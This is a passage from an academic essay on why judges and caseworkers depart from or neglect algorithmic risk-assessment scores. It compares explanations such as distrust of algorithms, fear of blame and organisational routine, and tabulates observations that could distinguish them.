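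Those supervisors and screeners said instead that they departed from scores because they had information the model lacked. Kawakami and colleagues give the fullest account of this explanation. If it is correct, departures should go in both directions and be concentrated in cases where someone can name a fact that the formula leaves out. They should become rarer if developers add that fact. If the fact also bears on the outcome, departures should improve predictions, but those of most bail judges in Angelova and her colleagues' research did not.

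Adding facts to a score can create new objections, however, because a judge may want to know more about each person but object to scoring that information. Judge Williams, who complained about gaps in her county's information, also worried that the scores gave too much weight to unemployment or an unfinished education. She thought these were more common in some groups and did not necessarily make anyone dangerous.

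The explanation fits the Virginia officer who never recommended bond for anyone charged with rape least well, because the state's table already took the charge into account.

### Procedures for show and reasons for an audience

Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory of decoupling can apply even if nobody fears or dislikes the score. It applies only where organisations avoid inspecting too closely what staff do with a procedure that legislatures, funders or other outsiders wanted. Pennsylvania's instrument fits the theory well, but Allegheny fits it poorly because an analytics team there met every month to discuss overrides.

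Schwarting and Ulbricht (2022), in *Why Organization Matters in “Algorithmic Discrimination”*, apply organisational theory to COMPAS, the commercial instrument also used in Eau Claire County. They did no new fieldwork and relied mainly on Christin's. They distinguish "if A, then B" rules from goals that let an official choose the means. In State A, a rule of the first kind made supervision compulsory after a high score. A judge instead has the goal of reaching a lawful sentence and decides what information to use. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a COMPAS score but do not have to. People with the same motive may therefore alter answers when a score triggers a fixed consequence, but leave the score unread when they can choose whether to use it.

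Schwarting and Ulbricht also explain how courts separate a score from the legal reasoning behind a decision. A judge has to present a decision as the correct application of law to facts so that the parties and higher courts can accept it. Schwarting and Ulbricht argue that this need shapes legal decisions more than the way judges reach them does. The stated reasons are not a record of what the judge was thinking. A score adds little to those reasons because it mostly condenses facts already in the file and does not help a judge decide whether a defendant's story is believable.

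Christin's observations support the explanation that practitioners neglect the scores. Officers routinely added score sheets to defendants' files, but no judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer mentioned the scores during the hearings she watched. The sheets were usually near the back of thick files and, unlike the other pages, had no handwritten notes. This is better evidence of neglect than an interview, in which practitioners might say things to impress the researcher. It isn't conclusive, since a judge can read a page without writing on it and deliberately not mention it.

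The bail judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* cited scores in open court. Esthappan argues that they did so to keep their legitimacy under conflicting demands. If so, whether judges cite a score would depend on who is listening and how hard the decision is to defend, not on how accurate they think the score is.

Schwarting and Ulbricht would agree that reasons given in court are meant for an audience. The difference is whether a score makes a good reason, which may depend on local practice, such as a law that requires judges to consider the assessment or a custom of announcing it at the start of the hearing. The legitimacy explanation is weakest in Allegheny, where investigators, parents and parents' lawyers cannot see the score, so a screener has little to gain from citing it.

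### Why stated reasons can mislead

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from what officials told researchers. Schwarting and Ulbricht treat judges' appeals to training and experience as professional "accounts", statements that present the judge as independent of politics and public opinion. A judge could give the same account whether they had read the score carefully or never opened it. Defence of professional skill may therefore seem a more common motive in interviews than it is, and fear of blame may seem rarer because it is less flattering to admit.

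Pruss treats distrust of algorithms as secondary partly because judges raised it later, when she asked about their concerns. But her published interview guide covers training and use of the instrument before risk assessment in general, so the order of the answers partly follows the order of the questions. For judges who knew where the notation was, that order is therefore weak evidence about which of their reasons came first. This doesn't affect her finding about judges who could not locate the notation, since they can't have ignored it out of distrust.

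People who agree to an interview also differ from those who refuse. In Pennsylvania, the volunteers probably knew more about the instrument than their colleagues did. A sample of volunteers may also include few officials who fear being watched, even in offices where many do, because that fear is a good reason to avoid a researcher.

Even people with no profession to defend may be unable to explain their choices fully. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. Differences in reported confidence accounted for only part of the effect that seeing the model's results had on this choice. An honest judge could likewise be mistaken about how much confidence in a score affected the decision to reject it.

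A single decision can also have several motives. When Judge Garcia detained the defendant with the extended magazine, she cited a fact that the instrument left out. She also believed that judges should bring their "life experience" to a score, and she would have risked public anger if she had released him and he had shot someone. All three considerations favoured detention, so we cannot tell from this case which of them determined her decision. Researchers would need cases in which the motives favour different decisions.

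### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table gives one possible observation of this kind for each pair of explanations. "Confidence" stands for lost confidence in algorithms, "skill" for the defence of professional skill and autonomy, and "routine" for organisational habit and poor fit.

| Pair | What to observe | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or skill | Staff receive equally accurate advice from a formula and from an outside expert | People who distrust algorithms reject only the formula; people defending their skill resist both |
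| Confidence or blame | Staff make some decisions anonymously | Only fear of blame predicts that they will then follow scores differently |
| Confidence or missing facts | Developers add a fact that staff wanted, with no gain in accuracy | Use rises if the missing fact was the real objection |
| Confidence or routine | A court moves the score from the back of the file to the front | Use rises if routine was the obstacle |
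| Confidence or legitimacy | The same judge receives helpful and unhelpful scores on one day | A distrustful judge dismisses both; one seeking legitimacy cites the helpful one |
| Skill or blame | A released defendant commits a widely reported crime | Fear of blame predicts harsher departures afterwards; defence of skill predicts no change |
| Skill or missing facts | The formula begins to cover more of what staff assess themselves | Staff who wanted the facts use it more; those defending their skill like it less |
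| Skill or routine | Judges get a detailed score that is easy to find and suits the decision | Use rises if routine was the obstacle; resistance grows if skill was at stake |
| Skill or legitimacy | Judges decide some cases in public and others in private | Judges seeking legitimacy cite scores more in public; those defending their skill avoid them in both |
| Blame or missing facts | The fact left out favours release, such as a new place in a treatment programme | Staff who care about the fact become more lenient; those who fear blame do not |
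| Blame or routine | A legislature endorses a recommendation but changes nothing about the form or the hearing | Decisions change if officials wanted protection from blame |
| Blame or legitimacy | Researchers compare decisions as well as stated reasons before and after scores arrive | Fear of blame should change decisions; a search for legitimacy may change only the reasons |
| Missing facts or routine | Staff list what the instrument counts | People who don't know what it counts can't be rejecting it for what it omits |
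| Missing facts or legitimacy | Cases share a missing fact, such as a weapon, but have opposite scores | Judges who care about the fact raise it in both; those seeking legitimacy raise it only when it helps |
| Routine or legitimacy | Records show whether a judge opened the score before deciding | A judge who never opened it but cites it afterwards is using it for legitimacy |

Some of these tests have already happened in part. The response to Kentucky's 2011 law favours blame over routine as an explanation for resistance, though respect for the legislature could also explain that response. The Pennsylvania enthusiasts liked their county's longer assessment, which favours the routine explanation over the skill one, but this evidence comes from a handful of judges.

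The last test in the table would be especially useful because it would rely on a record instead of a judge's memory. Courts that deliver risk reports electronically could log when a judge opens one. But if judges knew about the log, some would open reports just to be seen opening them, and others would resent the monitoring. On Brayne and Christin's account, the log could then cause the resistance researchers were trying to explain.
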